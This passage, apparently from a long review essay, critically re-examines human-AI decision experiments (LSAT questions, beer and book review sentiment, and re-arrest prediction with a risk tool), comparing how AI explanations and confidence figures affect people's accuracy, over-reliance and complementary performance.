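The explanations produced no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence alone (p = 0.64 for one argument and 0.87 for the adaptive version). With 100 people answering 20 questions each, the experiment could have missed a gain of about three points, but probably not one of ten points, the gain from the heatmap in the hotel study. Still, 66 percent of people who saw two arguments rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

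Bansal and colleagues then split the answers by whether the AI was right. A single argument for the AI's answer raised people's accuracy on the questions the AI got right and lowered it on those it got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. They suspected that this over-reliance, in the usual sense of the term, was why the explanations had failed to help. The LSAT evidence is thin because the AI made only seven mistakes, and only one of the two review tasks showed the same pattern.

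The result also helps explain the hotel study, where persuading people to follow a much stronger AI could raise their accuracy by itself. On the LSAT questions, the AI was only slightly better than people, so persuasion hardly changed their accuracy. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the LSAT experiment, make the general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations tend to increase trust whether or not the AI is right. This improves scores where the AI is better than the person and can reduce them where it is worse.

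People cannot beat both the AI and themselves by persuasion alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that if people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice, no complementary performance should be expected. Someone who follows the AI in a random share of disagreements gets an average of the two scores, which can't exceed the higher one. The LSAT participants did exceed it, so they probably had some ability to choose. (With four options, they could also have reached the right answer when both the AI and their own first attempt were wrong.)

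Research on more recent explanations has found similar problems. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a large language model, which people saw alongside an AI's recommendation, either all at once or one after another. It found no significant difference in accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance between these groups and a control group on either of its two types of task.

### The re-scoring

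Guo and colleagues re-scored only the LSAT task, because the original study's conclusions about explanations were the same for the review tasks. They gave one point for each correct answer and left out the bonuses. As in the hotel study, their ideal decision-maker chooses between a person's unaided answer and the AI's, and they had to estimate the missing unaided answers.

The baseline is the AI's accuracy of 65 percent. All four assisted groups beat it, which confirms the original claim of complementary performance, but they closed only a small part of the gap to the ceiling. If people were right on about half of the seven questions the AI missed, switching to their answers on those questions would add roughly 17 or 18 points, putting the ceiling a little above 80 percent. In the hotel study, switching could add at most 7 points. Matching the AI to the people therefore worked as a design,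 because it left something to gain from combining them.

The re-scoring also confirmed that the explanations had no significant effect on either reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too rarely) or discrimination loss (from following it on the wrong cases).

Guo and colleagues disagree with the original study about why participants fell short. Participants in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but when Guo and colleagues made the ideal decision-maker follow the AI as often as participants had, its score barely fell. Nearly all of the participants' shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

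Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter estimate of the ceiling. A clustering algorithm grouped similar signals, and the ideal decision-maker knew only how well the AI and people did within each group. They chose the number of groups by checking the estimates against data they had set aside. All the conclusions held, although Guo and colleagues called the reliance loss "modest" here and "very minor" in the main analysis. This check is less reassuring than it was for the 320 hotel reviews because everyone answered the same 20 questions. If the data were set aside at random, as the paper describes, the same questions would have appeared in both the data used to make the estimates and the data used to check them. The ideal decision-maker may therefore still have come close to knowing the correct answer to each question, in which case the ceiling and the discrimination loss are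 both too high.

Participants could also choose answers that the ideal decision-maker isn't allowed to choose. A participant who read the argument for the AI's second choice might have switched to it, even if it was neither the AI's answer nor their own first thought. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem for tasks with numerical answers, but it can also arise with four options.

### How over-reliance can cost so little

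People relied on the AI too much but lost almost nothing by it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Its numbers fit what is known about the experiment, but the split between the rows is made up. Suppose five people each answer the 20 questions, giving 100 answers. The AI is right on 65, people alone on 58, and people with the AI's help on 70. People's unaided answers differ from the AI's in 55 cases, and they follow the AI in 38 of those.

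| Unaided answer and AI's answer | Number of answers | Ideal decision-maker follows AI | Participants follow AI | Ideal decision-maker held to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 39 | – | – | – |
| Same answer, wrong | 6 | – | – | – |
| Only the AI right | 26 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Only the person right | 19 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | 0 to 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Total times AI followed | | 26 to 36 | 38 | 38 |
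| Total correct | | 84 | 70 | 82 |

The fifth row covers disagreements in which both answers are wrong, which can happen with four options but not on a yes/no question. In these 10 cases it makes no difference whose answer the participant gives, so the best level of reliance is a range, from 26 to 36 of the 55 disagreements. The participants followed the AI 38 times, so they over-relied. But an ideal decision-maker that had to follow the AI 38 times would lose only two correct answers, because it would follow the AI in all 10 harmless cases before any case where the participant was right. The reliance loss is therefore 2 of the 19 points between baseline and ceiling, or about 0.11. The discrimination loss is 12 of the 19, or about 0.63.

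Ties like these are the extreme case, but following the AI too often also does little harm when the person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right on the doubtful questions. Guo and colleagues imagine a person and an AI who are both guessing. Every level of reliance between 0 and 100 percent would then give about the same results, and a researcher who measured only the distance from the best level would wrongly find a serious problem.

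The usual definition of over-reliance can make the problem look even larger, because it counts every acceptance of wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, still defines the term that way. In the table, participants gave the AI's answer in 22 of the 35 cases where it was wrong, which is an over-reliance rate of 63 percent on the usual measure. But in 6 of those 22 cases, the person would have chosen the same wrong answer unaided, and in another 6 they would have chosen a different wrong answer. They would have answered correctly without the AI in only the other 10.

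Even those 10 were not necessarily bad decisions when the participants made them. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question and the person is right 40 percent of the time, it is sensible to follow the AI on all such questions, including those where it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call the usual definition of reliance outcome-graded because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. They distinguish it from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues present their method as a way to calculate strategy-graded reliance.

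The original researchers were right that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. But the re-scoring shows that this does not account well for the missing gains, because lowering people's overall reliance on the AI to the right level would have recovered very little of them.

### Which answers to trust

The two diagnoses lead to different advice for designers. If participants trust the AI too much, the obvious remedies are warnings or reminders of how often it is wrong. In the example, following the AI a tenth less often on every kind of disagreement would bring participants within the ideal range but lower their score from 70 to about 69. If they instead still followed it 38 times, but in four more cases where only the AI was right and four fewer where only they were, their score would rise to 78.

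Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations to help people recognize which questions the AI is likely to get right or wrong. These explanations would give information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, instead of describing how the AI reached its answer, as LIME and SHAP do. This is sensible, but every group with AI help in the experiment already saw a version of this information, the AI's confidence for each question, and a large discrimination loss remained. The confidence figures may have been poor. For the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues adjusted them to match how often the AI was right. For the LSAT, they describe only rescaling the figures so that the top two options added up to 100 percent, which makes the AI look more confident than it was. Better figures might have helped more, but nobody has tested that on these questions.

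The adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less when its confidence was low, as intended, but accuracy didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. People also had to catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence, and when they rejected a doubtful answer, they still had to solve the question themselves. Rejecting an answer here left three options, whereas rejecting a wrong answer on a yes/no task leaves only the right one.

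Fok and Weld propose a stricter condition, arguing that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. Their standard example is a maze. Finding a route takes a long time, but if the AI highlights one, anybody can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. In their survey of earlier experiments, all five whose explanations allowed this kind of checking showed complementary performance. They say the LSAT arguments do not allow it, which seems right, since the writer had made the wrong arguments as plausible as the right ones. Participants' accounts also support this. Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. Only 2 percent of those whose LSAT comments they analyzed described using the explanations to check the AI, compared with 17 percent on the review tasks.

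Checking also takes effort for a person, but not for the ideal decision-maker. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who must choose between accepting the AI's answer and working out their own. If thinking takes effort, accepting can be rational even when the person's own answer would be more likely to be right. An LSAT question took about a minute. If that minute raised someone's chance of being right by ten percentage points, it added three cents to their expected pay, plus a slightly better chance of a bonus. A participant who accepted some answers without working through the question would have had little idea which ones were wrong, so saving effort this way would appear in the re-scoring mostly as discrimination loss. In the revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues list low motivation as a possible cause and better incentives among the remedies. They add that people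 may choose badly because they misjudge either the AI's chances of being right or their own, and that the researchers' two-way split can't distinguish these.

They also concede that the two losses are hard to address separately, since in practice fixing one will probably affect the other. In the example, if the participants rejected the AI in four more of the cases where only they were right, and changed nothing else, they would follow it 34 times instead of 38. Their score would rise to 74, and both losses would shrink.

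## Judging the sentiment of product reviews

The other two tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study were much easier for people than LSAT questions or fake hotel reviews. Participants read a review of a beer or a book and decided whether it was mostly positive or negative. Hullman and colleagues re-scored both tasks with the 2025 version of the method in their 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper. They concluded that the explanations gave people almost no information that their own decisions didn't already reflect, and that the small change in accuracy was therefore unsurprising.

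### Fifty beers and fifty books

The beer and book tasks each used 50 reviews with a clear right answer. In pilot studies, people working alone were right about 87 percent of the time on beer and 85 percent on books. Bansal and colleagues picked the final reviews so that the AI, a version of RoBERTa trained on reviews of the same kind, would get 42 of the 50 right, or 84 percent. In the main study, people working alone on the beer reviews scored 82 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent. On the book reviews, the same help raised accuracy by only 2.2 percent in relative terms. People struggled with many beer reviews that the AI got right, but with few such book reviews.

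Participants found out after every review whether they had been right. They earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if they finished above 90 percent or a dollar if they finished above 95. Four groups of about 100 people saw highlighted text as well as the AI's answer and confidence:

- **Top-1:** LIME picked out the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, and the screen showed them in the colour of that answer's button.
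- **Top-2:** the screen also showed the words that counted most towards the opposite answer, in the other colour.
- **Adaptive:** people saw the top-1 display when the AI's confidence was above its median of about 89 percent, and the top-2 display otherwise.
- **Expert:** one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase from the review for each answer, and the screen showed one or both phrases by the adaptive rule.

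### Informative to whom?

The published data include these explanations, so Hullman and colleagues didn't have to recreate them as they did for the hotel reviews. They gave one point for each correct answer and ignored the bonuses. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, warns against giving participants one payoff and judging them by another. The mismatch does little harm here because an ideal decision-maker would choose the more likely answer with or without the bonuses, though the bonuses may have made people try harder.

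Some of the highlights were informative to the ideal decision-maker without the review. On the book reviews, the top-1 highlights alone held about half the total value of information. Much of that value probably came from the colour of the highlights, which revealed the AI's answer. Someone who judged by colour alone would be right 84 percent of the time. If half of the reviews were positive, that would be 34 points better than guessing, which is more than half of the possible 50-point gain.

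Hullman and colleagues then asked how much the highlights would help an ideal decision-maker who already had people's decisions. Every type of highlight added approximately nothing, except top-1 highlights on book reviews.

An explanation can be informative and still tell a particular audience nothing new. Suppose there are 100 reviews, half of them positive, and highlights point to the right answer on 84. Without the highlights, skilled readers get 89 right and unskilled readers get 60. The 84 and the 89 match the beer task, and the other numbers are made up.

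| | Skilled readers | Unskilled readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and highlights both right | 80 | 52 |
| Only the highlights right | 4 | 32 |
| Only the reader right | 9 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 8 |
| Ideal decision-maker given the highlights alone | 84 | 84 |
| Ideal decision-maker given the reader's answers alone | 89 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker given both | 89 | 84 |
| New information in the highlights | 0 | 24 |

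Using the highlights alone, the ideal decision-maker scores 34 points above guessing in both columns. When a skilled reader disagrees with the highlights, the reader is right 9 times out of 13, so the ideal decision-maker sides with the reader every time and gains nothing from the highlights. When an unskilled reader disagrees with them, the highlights are right 32 times out of 40.

The highlights could still help skilled readers if some were more reliable than others. Suppose 5 of the 13 disagreements involve unusually strong words, and the highlights are right on 4 of those 5. The ideal decision-maker would then follow the highlights on those five reviews and the reader on the other eight, and score 92. The top-1 highlights on books must have had a similar advantage.

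The adaptive display gave people information that was useful but not new. The AI was right on 24 out of 25 reviews when the display highlighted one side, and on 18 out of 25 when it highlighted both. Someone who knew this could tell the safe predictions from the doubtful ones by counting the colours. But the number of colours depended only on the AI's confidence, which the screen already showed as a percentage.

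Participants' decisions also contained a larger share of the total value of information than in the hotel experiment, where the share was only about a fifth. An ideal decision-maker who saw just one assisted participant's answer to each beer review would be right about 89 percent of the time. If guessing is right 50 percent of the time, that is a gain of 39 percentage points out of a possible 50, or nearly four fifths.

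The estimate of zero new information is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 50 reviews per task. Almost every review has its own set of highlights, so Hullman and colleagues grouped similar sets to stop the ideal decision-maker from memorizing the answers. Larger groups hide more of the information in an explanation. Some seems to have been lost for top-1 on books, where the reported value of about half is lower than the colour alone should provide.

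### What happened to accuracy

The behavioral values compare each group with the people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.01 [0.00, 0.02] | −0.01 [−0.02, 0.00] |
| Top-2 | 0.00 [−0.01, 0.01] | −0.02 [−0.03, −0.01] |
| Adaptive | 0.01 [0.00, 0.02] | −0.01 [−0.02, 0.00] |
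| Expert | 0.00 [−0.01, 0.01] | 0.00 [−0.01, 0.01] |

Of the eight intervals, only the one for top-2 highlights on beer reviews clearly excludes zero. Those highlights lowered accuracy by about two points. Four other intervals end at 0.00 after rounding, so they don't establish an effect in either direction. The remaining three clearly include zero.

Even the harm from top-2 is doubtful. In Bansal and colleagues' own tests on the beer reviews, the top-1 group scored 1.18 standard errors below the confidence-only group, and the top-2 group scored another 0.85 below the top-1 group. The top-2 group was therefore about two standard errors below the confidence-only group, which is borderline for a single comparison. If there were no real effects, eight independent comparisons would still have about a one in three chance of producing at least one result like this.

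The table is better evidence that the highlights did not help much. Every interval rules out a gain of more than about two points, whereas heatmaps and similar reviews added 8 to 10 points in the hotel experiment. The highlights may still have saved time, which accuracy does not measure. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent on beer reviews and 32 percent on book reviews said the highlights helped them get through the text faster.

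People also liked the expert phrases. For beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. For book reviews, the figures were 65 and 49 percent. The phrases did not measurably improve accuracy for either kind of review.

### A prediction made afterwards

Hullman and colleagues write that their framework, if applied before the study, "would have predicted explanations would not be effective for this task". The necessary data could have existed by then: the labelled reviews, the highlights, and a sample of people's decisions without explanations, which a pilot study could have supplied.

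But Hullman and colleagues made this claim after the results were known, using the same data, and they hadn't said beforehand how little new information would count as too little. Their reasoning also has a gap. In their framework, an explanation can help by telling people something new or by helping them read the case better, and the finding of almost no new information concerns only the first. On the beer reviews, people with the AI's help still got 11 percent wrong, although Bansal and colleagues had chosen reviews whose text made the answer clear. Much of what these people needed was presumably in the text, and highlights might have directed them to it. For the hotel reviews, Hullman and colleagues argue that most of an explanation's potential lies in this kind of help. To predict failure on the beer reviews, they would have had to assume that the highlights wouldn't provide that help.

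The detailed results don't support the prediction very well either. Top-1 on books was the only explanation with new information, and it raised accuracy by about a point. Accuracy rose by the same amount with the adaptive highlights on books, which had almost no new information. The calculation also can't predict harm, because extra information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off. If top-2 did hurt people on the beer reviews, the framework can't explain why.

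The original researchers had predicted part of the null result. After a pilot on beer reviews with a simpler AI showed no significant gain from highlights, they correctly expected top-1 to do about as well as confidence alone in the main study. They also expected the adaptive highlights to improve accuracy and the expert phrases to improve it further, and the calculation would have been a better guide on both points. Hullman and colleagues' claim is plausible, but a method that predicted "no effect" for every explanation would have done just as well on these two tasks. Only predictions made before the data came in, on tasks where some explanations work and others fail, could show that the calculation adds something.

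### Phrases chosen by a person

The proof that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker assumes that the explanation was computed from the case and the AI's prediction. The expert phrases came from a person, who may have had information the AI lacked, so the proof may not cover them.

The researcher who chose the phrases understood sarcasm and probably knew something about beer. This general knowledge doesn't undermine the proof, because the researcher brought the same knowledge to every review and the ideal decision-maker knows how phrases chosen this way relate to the correct labels. The proof assumes a fixed procedure, and a person might not choose the same phrase twice, but Blackwell's theorem, on which the proof rests, also covers choices that involve chance. But the choice must not depend on a fact about the particular review that its text doesn't reveal. The most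 obvious such fact is the correct label. If the researcher knew that a review was positive and therefore picked a stronger phrase for the positive side, the phrase would be a clue to the answer, and the proof would fail.

Bansal and colleagues do not mention hiding the labels from the researcher, so even this broader argument may not apply. Any leak probably added little, because the text of these reviews already makes the right answer nearly certain. A leak could have mattered more on the LSAT, where the questions were harder.

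In the re-scoring, comparing the phrases with the full review could not have exposed a leak. Hullman and colleagues group the data first by explanation and prediction, and only then by the wording of the reviews, so an explanation can never appear to add information to the text. Any leaked information would have been counted as information in the review. Their comparison with people's decisions doesn't have this restriction, and the expert phrases added almost nothing there either.

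This may be because the instructions required the researcher to find a convincing phrase for each answer, including the wrong one. Most reviews contain at least one sentence that makes a fair case for the wrong side. Bansal and colleagues came to suspect that explanations should help people notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong, rather than be as convincing as possible.

### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

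Fok and Weld argue instead that the highlights failed because highlighting parts of a product review doesn't let people verify the AI's answer. In their example, a film review begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI answers "positive" and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so the explanation looks sound, and a reader has to go through the rest of the review to find the mistake.

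They contrast this with a question about where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says he was born there. Both explanations consist of highlighted text, but this one is enough to confirm the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree. In their maze example, an explanation that showed 90 percent of the route might still save enough effort to be useful. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, they expect that showing only a route to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because people could not compare it with the others. They expect that showing the shortest routes to all three would help. Top-2 highlights look a little like showing all three routes, since they present the case for each answer. But while comparing the routes' lengths settles which exit is nearest, the stronger of two highlighted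 phrases may not reflect the reviewer's overall opinion.

Hullman and colleagues reply that, in decision-theoretic terms, verifiability matters only insofar as the explanation directly reveals the truth. They object that a focus on verifiability ignores how explanations, predictions and the features of a case are related. An explanation that proves nothing by itself might still help someone make better use of the case's features.

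The reply is right that people can benefit from information they cannot check, but it misdescribes Fok and Weld's main example. A person can't tell whether a route is good from the route alone. They have to compare it with the walls of the maze, which are features of the case, so in Hullman and colleagues' terms the highlighted route has mostly contextual value. Verification is therefore one way to help people use information in the case, and the real disagreement is over whether other ways matter in practice.

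The sentiment results mostly don't distinguish between the two accounts. Under both, we would expect little or no gain from seven of the eight explanations, because the highlights weren't enough to determine the answer and contained little new information. The exception is the top-1 explanation for book reviews, which contained new information but made the answer no easier to check than the top-1 explanation for beer reviews did.

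Some people seem to have used the highlights well. On the book reviews that the AI got wrong, Bansal and colleagues found that people with top-1 highlights were about 5 percent more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. The AI was wrong on 16 percent of the reviews, so if the 5 percent means percentage points, the overall gain is 0.8 of a point, about equal to the whole behavioral value of 0.01. One would hope to see this from an explanation with new information, but the evidence comes from only eight reviews. On beer reviews, top-1 highlights made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

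Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation. Most people could judge those eight book reviews correctly by themselves, so participants may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. But the people who saw only the AI's confidence saw the same mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on books than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

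The group that saw no highlights provides better evidence that help doesn't have to be checkable. A confidence figure gives people no way to verify an answer, yet people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 percent on beer reviews, compared with 82 percent for people alone and 84 percent for the AI. Fok and Weld acknowledge this result, and it doesn't contradict them as long as a confidence figure isn't an explanation. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers so often leave such figures out of explainable AI. If confidence figures do count as explanations, the most useful explanation in these two tasks was one that nobody could check. However, the study had no group that saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so some or all of the seven-point gain may have come from the answer alone.

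## Predicting re-arrest with a risk assessment tool

In the sentiment experiment, a confidence figure alone may have helped people more than any highlighted text. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-scored in 2024 offered only such a figure. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether the police would re-arrest particular offenders. Participants had help from a risk assessment tool, a statistical model that estimates the probability of re-arrest.

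Participants saw the tool's estimate, such as 60 percent, but no explanation of how the tool reached it. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help. It can help answer whether people use AI advice better if they first commit to their own answer, and whether they do better when they answer with a probability than with yes or no. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) did test explanations of re-arrest predictions. Different kinds of explanation helped people judge the model's accuracy, fairness or calibration, but they did not improve the combined accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's own predictions.

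### The experiment

Fogliato and colleagues drew a sample of about 3,500 profiles from the records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Each profile was a short paragraph giving the offender's race, sex, age, current charge, and earlier arrests and charges. Participants learned from the instructions that the re-arrest rate within three years was 42 percent.

The tool was correct about 66 percent of the time, if an estimate above 50 percent counts as a prediction of re-arrest. It had all the information in the profiles, plus counts of past arrests for particular types of crime, but those counts made almost no difference to its accuracy.

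More than 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers started the survey. About 900 failed an attention check in which the profile stated the answer, and 531 remained in the final data. Each judged 40 offenders. They judged the first 14 without the tool and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They judged the next 25 with the tool but got no feedback. For these 25, 260 people saw the tool's estimate together with the profile (the immediate group). The other 271 answered from the profile alone, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers (the answer-first group).

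For each of 25 offenders, participants set a probability of re-arrest with a slider and made a yes/no prediction. They earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to 20 cents per offender. The bonus depended on whether the yes/no prediction was right for 12 of the offenders, and on the Brier score of the probability for the other 13. To earn as much as possible, a participant would have said "yes" whenever their probability was above 50 percent and "no" whenever it was below.

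### No difference in accuracy

Fogliato and colleagues wanted to know whether people who see the tool's estimate right away anchor on it, starting from the tool's number and adjusting it too little. Asking people for their own answer first might prevent this. In an earlier experiment that Fogliato and colleagues cite, people who gave their own answer first went on to make better predictions.

| | Immediate group | Answer-first group |
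|---|---|---|
| Yes/no predictions that were right | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Yes/no predictions that differed from the tool's | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Average distance between the person's probability and the tool's | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |

This time there was no sign of anchoring. The two groups were about equally accurate, and their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was that the answer-first group ended up with probabilities 17 percent closer to the tool's, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own opinion felt freer to accept the tool's, while people in the immediate group may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it.

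### The re-scoring

Guo and colleagues' baseline is whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI, and here that is the risk assessment tool. On the yes/no task, both groups fell about nine points short of the tool, so neither achieved complementary performance.

The baseline was slightly higher for the immediate group than for the answer-first group, and the ceilings also differed, so Guo and colleagues argue that comparing raw scores is misleading. If two groups score the same but one had better advice, that group did worse. Relative to its own baseline and ceiling, the answer-first group did better. It had a lower reliance loss (from following the tool too often or too rarely) but a slightly higher discrimination loss (from following it on the wrong cases). They report this pattern for both the yes/no predictions and the probabilities. They conclude that answering first can improve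 people's reliance on the AI, but doesn't necessarily help them tell which predictions to trust. They present this as contradicting the original finding that the groups were similar.

The difference in baselines is probably due to chance. Both groups used the same tool, so its accuracy could differ between them only because they saw different offenders. For 318 of the 531 participants, Fogliato and colleagues picked sets of offenders on which the tool was right 16 or 17 times out of 25. The other 213 saw random sets, and that alone could produce a gap of about half a point. Correcting for the gap is fair, but the gap is not evidence about the effect of answering first.

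The re-scoring refines Fogliato and colleagues' conclusion more than it overturns it. They found no difference in how well the groups performed, but were surprised that the answer-first group's probabilities were closer to the tool's.

### A conflicting sentence in the appendix

Guo and colleagues are inconsistent about which group had the lower reliance loss. They name the answer-first group in the main text but the immediate group in one sentence of an appendix, where they repeat the analysis with a stricter estimate of the ceiling.

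The sentence is almost certainly a slip. The appendix has its own chart of the stricter results, and according to notes on both that chart and the one in the main text, the answer-first group had less reliance loss. The sentence also cites a chart from a different experiment. The appendix opens with the statement that all the conclusions held under the stricter estimate, which would be false if this one had reversed. Most likely, someone swapped the names of the two groups, and Guo and colleagues did not correct the sentence in their revised version.

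The text reports which loss is larger but gives no figures for either, so the size of the difference is unclear. There are also reasons to doubt that the method can measure this difference well.

### First answers that nobody gave

To calculate how often someone followed the tool, Guo and colleagues need to know what that person would have answered without it. They have these answers for the answer-first group but can only estimate them for the immediate group, as in the hotel and LSAT studies.

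The original paper gives enough detail to calculate how often participants followed the tool. For every 100 offenders, the answer-first group initially disagreed with the tool's yes/no prediction on about 38. They changed their answer on about 10 of the 100, 7 of them to match the tool. They therefore followed the tool in 7 of 38 disagreements, or 18 percent. The tool was right in about 24 of the 38 and the person in about 14, so these participants relied on the tool far too little, unlike the LSAT participants, who relied on the AI too much.

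Estimating first answers can make people appear to follow the tool much more often than they do. Suppose a participant in the immediate group would have said "no" without help, sees that the tool's estimate is low, and says "no". If the estimated first answer is "yes", the calculation wrongly counts this person as having changed their answer to follow the tool. If Guo and colleagues used recorded answers for one group and estimates for the other, the two reliance losses are not comparable. If they used estimates for both, the comparison is fairer but ignores the recorded answers, which are the best data in the study.

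On the yes/no task, the two groups also gave the same answer as the tool equally often, so it is unclear what difference in behavior a difference in reliance loss would reflect. The groups did behave differently when giving probabilities, but the method is poorly suited to probabilities. Its ideal decision-maker has to choose either the person's number or the tool's, whereas participants usually settled somewhere in between. On average they moved 37 percent of the way towards the tool's number, and 29 of the 271 people in the answer-first group chose the midpoint every time.

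An answer between the person's estimate and the tool's can be better than either. If the person says 60 percent, the tool says 30 percent and the true chance is 45 percent, the midpoint is correct, but it is not one of the two permitted answers. The supposed ceiling can therefore be lower than what a sensible participant could earn. The definition of reliance is also awkward here because, taken literally, it counts someone who moved from 60 percent to 31 percent after seeing an estimate of 30 percent as not following the tool. Guo and colleagues leave an extension to numerical answers for future work.

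### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling is even more uncertain than in the other two studies. By the rough figures above, someone choosing between the person's answer and the tool's with perfect hindsight would get about 81 percent of cases right. That is the 66 percent the tool got right plus the 14 percent or so that only the person got right. As in the hotel study, Guo and colleagues' main estimate allows the decision-maker something close to hindsight.

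The available information limits accuracy more for re-arrest than for hotel reviews or exam questions. A careful enough reader can work out the answer to an LSAT question, but of two offenders with identical profiles, one may be re-arrested and the other not. Fogliato and colleagues trained four types of statistical model on the full records, and each was right about 66 percent of the time. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from events no profile could reveal, though it doesn't rule out a more accurate model.

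People's own predictions probably add little to the tool's, because they came from the same profiles. Fogliato and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect participants to outperform a tool with access to everything the participants could see. A realistic ceiling may therefore be only slightly higher than the tool's 66 percent. Both losses are shares of the distance between baseline and ceiling, so they could be several times larger with a realistic ceiling than with one of 81 percent. The stricter estimate reduces this problem, and Guo and colleagues say it led to the same conclusions. But the finding that answering first improves reliance remains tentative. There is firmer support for the original finding that answering first brought people's probabilities closer to those of a better forecaster without making their predictions measurably more accurate.

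### Are people better with probabilities?

Guo and colleagues also compared probability answers with yes/no predictions by scoring both with the payoff 1 − (*a* − θ)², where *a* is the answer and θ is 1 for re-arrest and 0 otherwise. They found that participants scored much higher when giving probabilities, and concluded that people are better at the probability task.

The payoff function alone would produce a large difference in scores. A yes/no prediction counts as an answer of 1 or 0, so it earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the offenders would earn 0.5 on average by tossing a coin, but would be certain to earn 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 by always answering 50 percent.

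A fairer starting point is the best fixed answer for each task, which the 2025 analysis uses as its prior-only baseline. With a re-arrest rate of 42 percent, always predicting "no" scores 0.58, and always estimating a 42 percent probability scores 1 − (0.42 × 0.58² + 0.58 × 0.42²), or about 0.756.

Fogliato and colleagues don't report participants' average Brier score, but one can estimate it from the bonuses. Participants could earn up to $2.40 from the 12 yes/no predictions and up to $2.60 from the 13 probabilities. They got 57.5 percent of the yes/no predictions right, which would have earned them $1.38 on average. The average bonus was $3.37, which leaves $1.99 for the probabilities, or 0.765 of the maximum. That fraction could be off by nearly 0.01 because the survey chose at random which answers counted.

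The tool's score on the probability task also has to be estimated. When one offender who was re-arrested and one who was not are picked at random, the tool gives the re-arrested offender the higher risk score 70 percent of the time. Assuming its risk scores follow bell curves and are well calibrated, a tool this good would score about 0.785 on the task.

| | Yes/no prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
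| Coin toss, or always 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Best fixed answer ("no", or 42 percent) | 0.58 | 0.756 |
| Participants with the tool | 0.575 | about 0.765 |
| Tool alone | 0.663 | about 0.785 |

Participants scored about 0.19 higher with probabilities, but the best fixed answer also scores 0.176 higher, so the payoff function accounts for more than 90 percent of the gap. Someone who always answered "no" and 42 percent, regardless of the profile or estimate, could have expected a bonus of $3.36, a cent less than the average participant received.

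Guo and colleagues' claim holds only as a small difference relative to each task's own baseline. Participants did slightly worse than the best fixed answer when they made yes/no predictions and slightly better when they gave probabilities, gaining perhaps a third of what they could have by copying the tool. They fell short of the 2024 baseline, which is the tool's own score, by 0.088 with yes/no predictions and by about 0.02 with probabilities. Those two shortfalls are not directly comparable either, since there was less to gain from good information on the probability task.

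Guo and colleagues have a second piece of evidence that is harder to explain by hedging. People with the tool outscored people alone when they gave probabilities, but not when they made yes/no predictions. This compares scores within each task, so the advantage from hedging cancels out. In the original results, too, the answer-first group became significantly better at ranking offenders by risk after seeing the tool's estimate, while the accuracy of their yes/no predictions rose only from 56.7 to 57.6 percent, which was not significant. The tool did improve people's probabilities, and an experiment that recorded only yes/no predictions would have missed it.

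People did not necessarily know more when they answered with probabilities. Offenders for whom participants predicted re-arrest had a re-arrest rate of about 50 percent, and the others had a rate of about 31 percent. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the yes/no predictions could answer 50 percent after every "yes" and 31 percent after every "no", and would earn about 0.765 on the probability task, as much as participants earned with their own probabilities. The same predictions would not help on the yes/no task. Even after a "yes", re-arrest is no more likely than not, so the ideal decision-maker would have no reason to change its choice.

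Participants' predictions also did not always match their own probability estimates. They predicted re-arrest for 26 percent of the offenders whose probability of re-arrest they had put below 50 percent. Only about a third of participants always predicted re-arrest when their estimate was above 50 percent and no re-arrest when it was below. When Fogliato and colleagues applied this rule to the participants' estimates, excluding those of exactly 50 percent, accuracy rose from 57.6 to 59.2 percent, but the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance.

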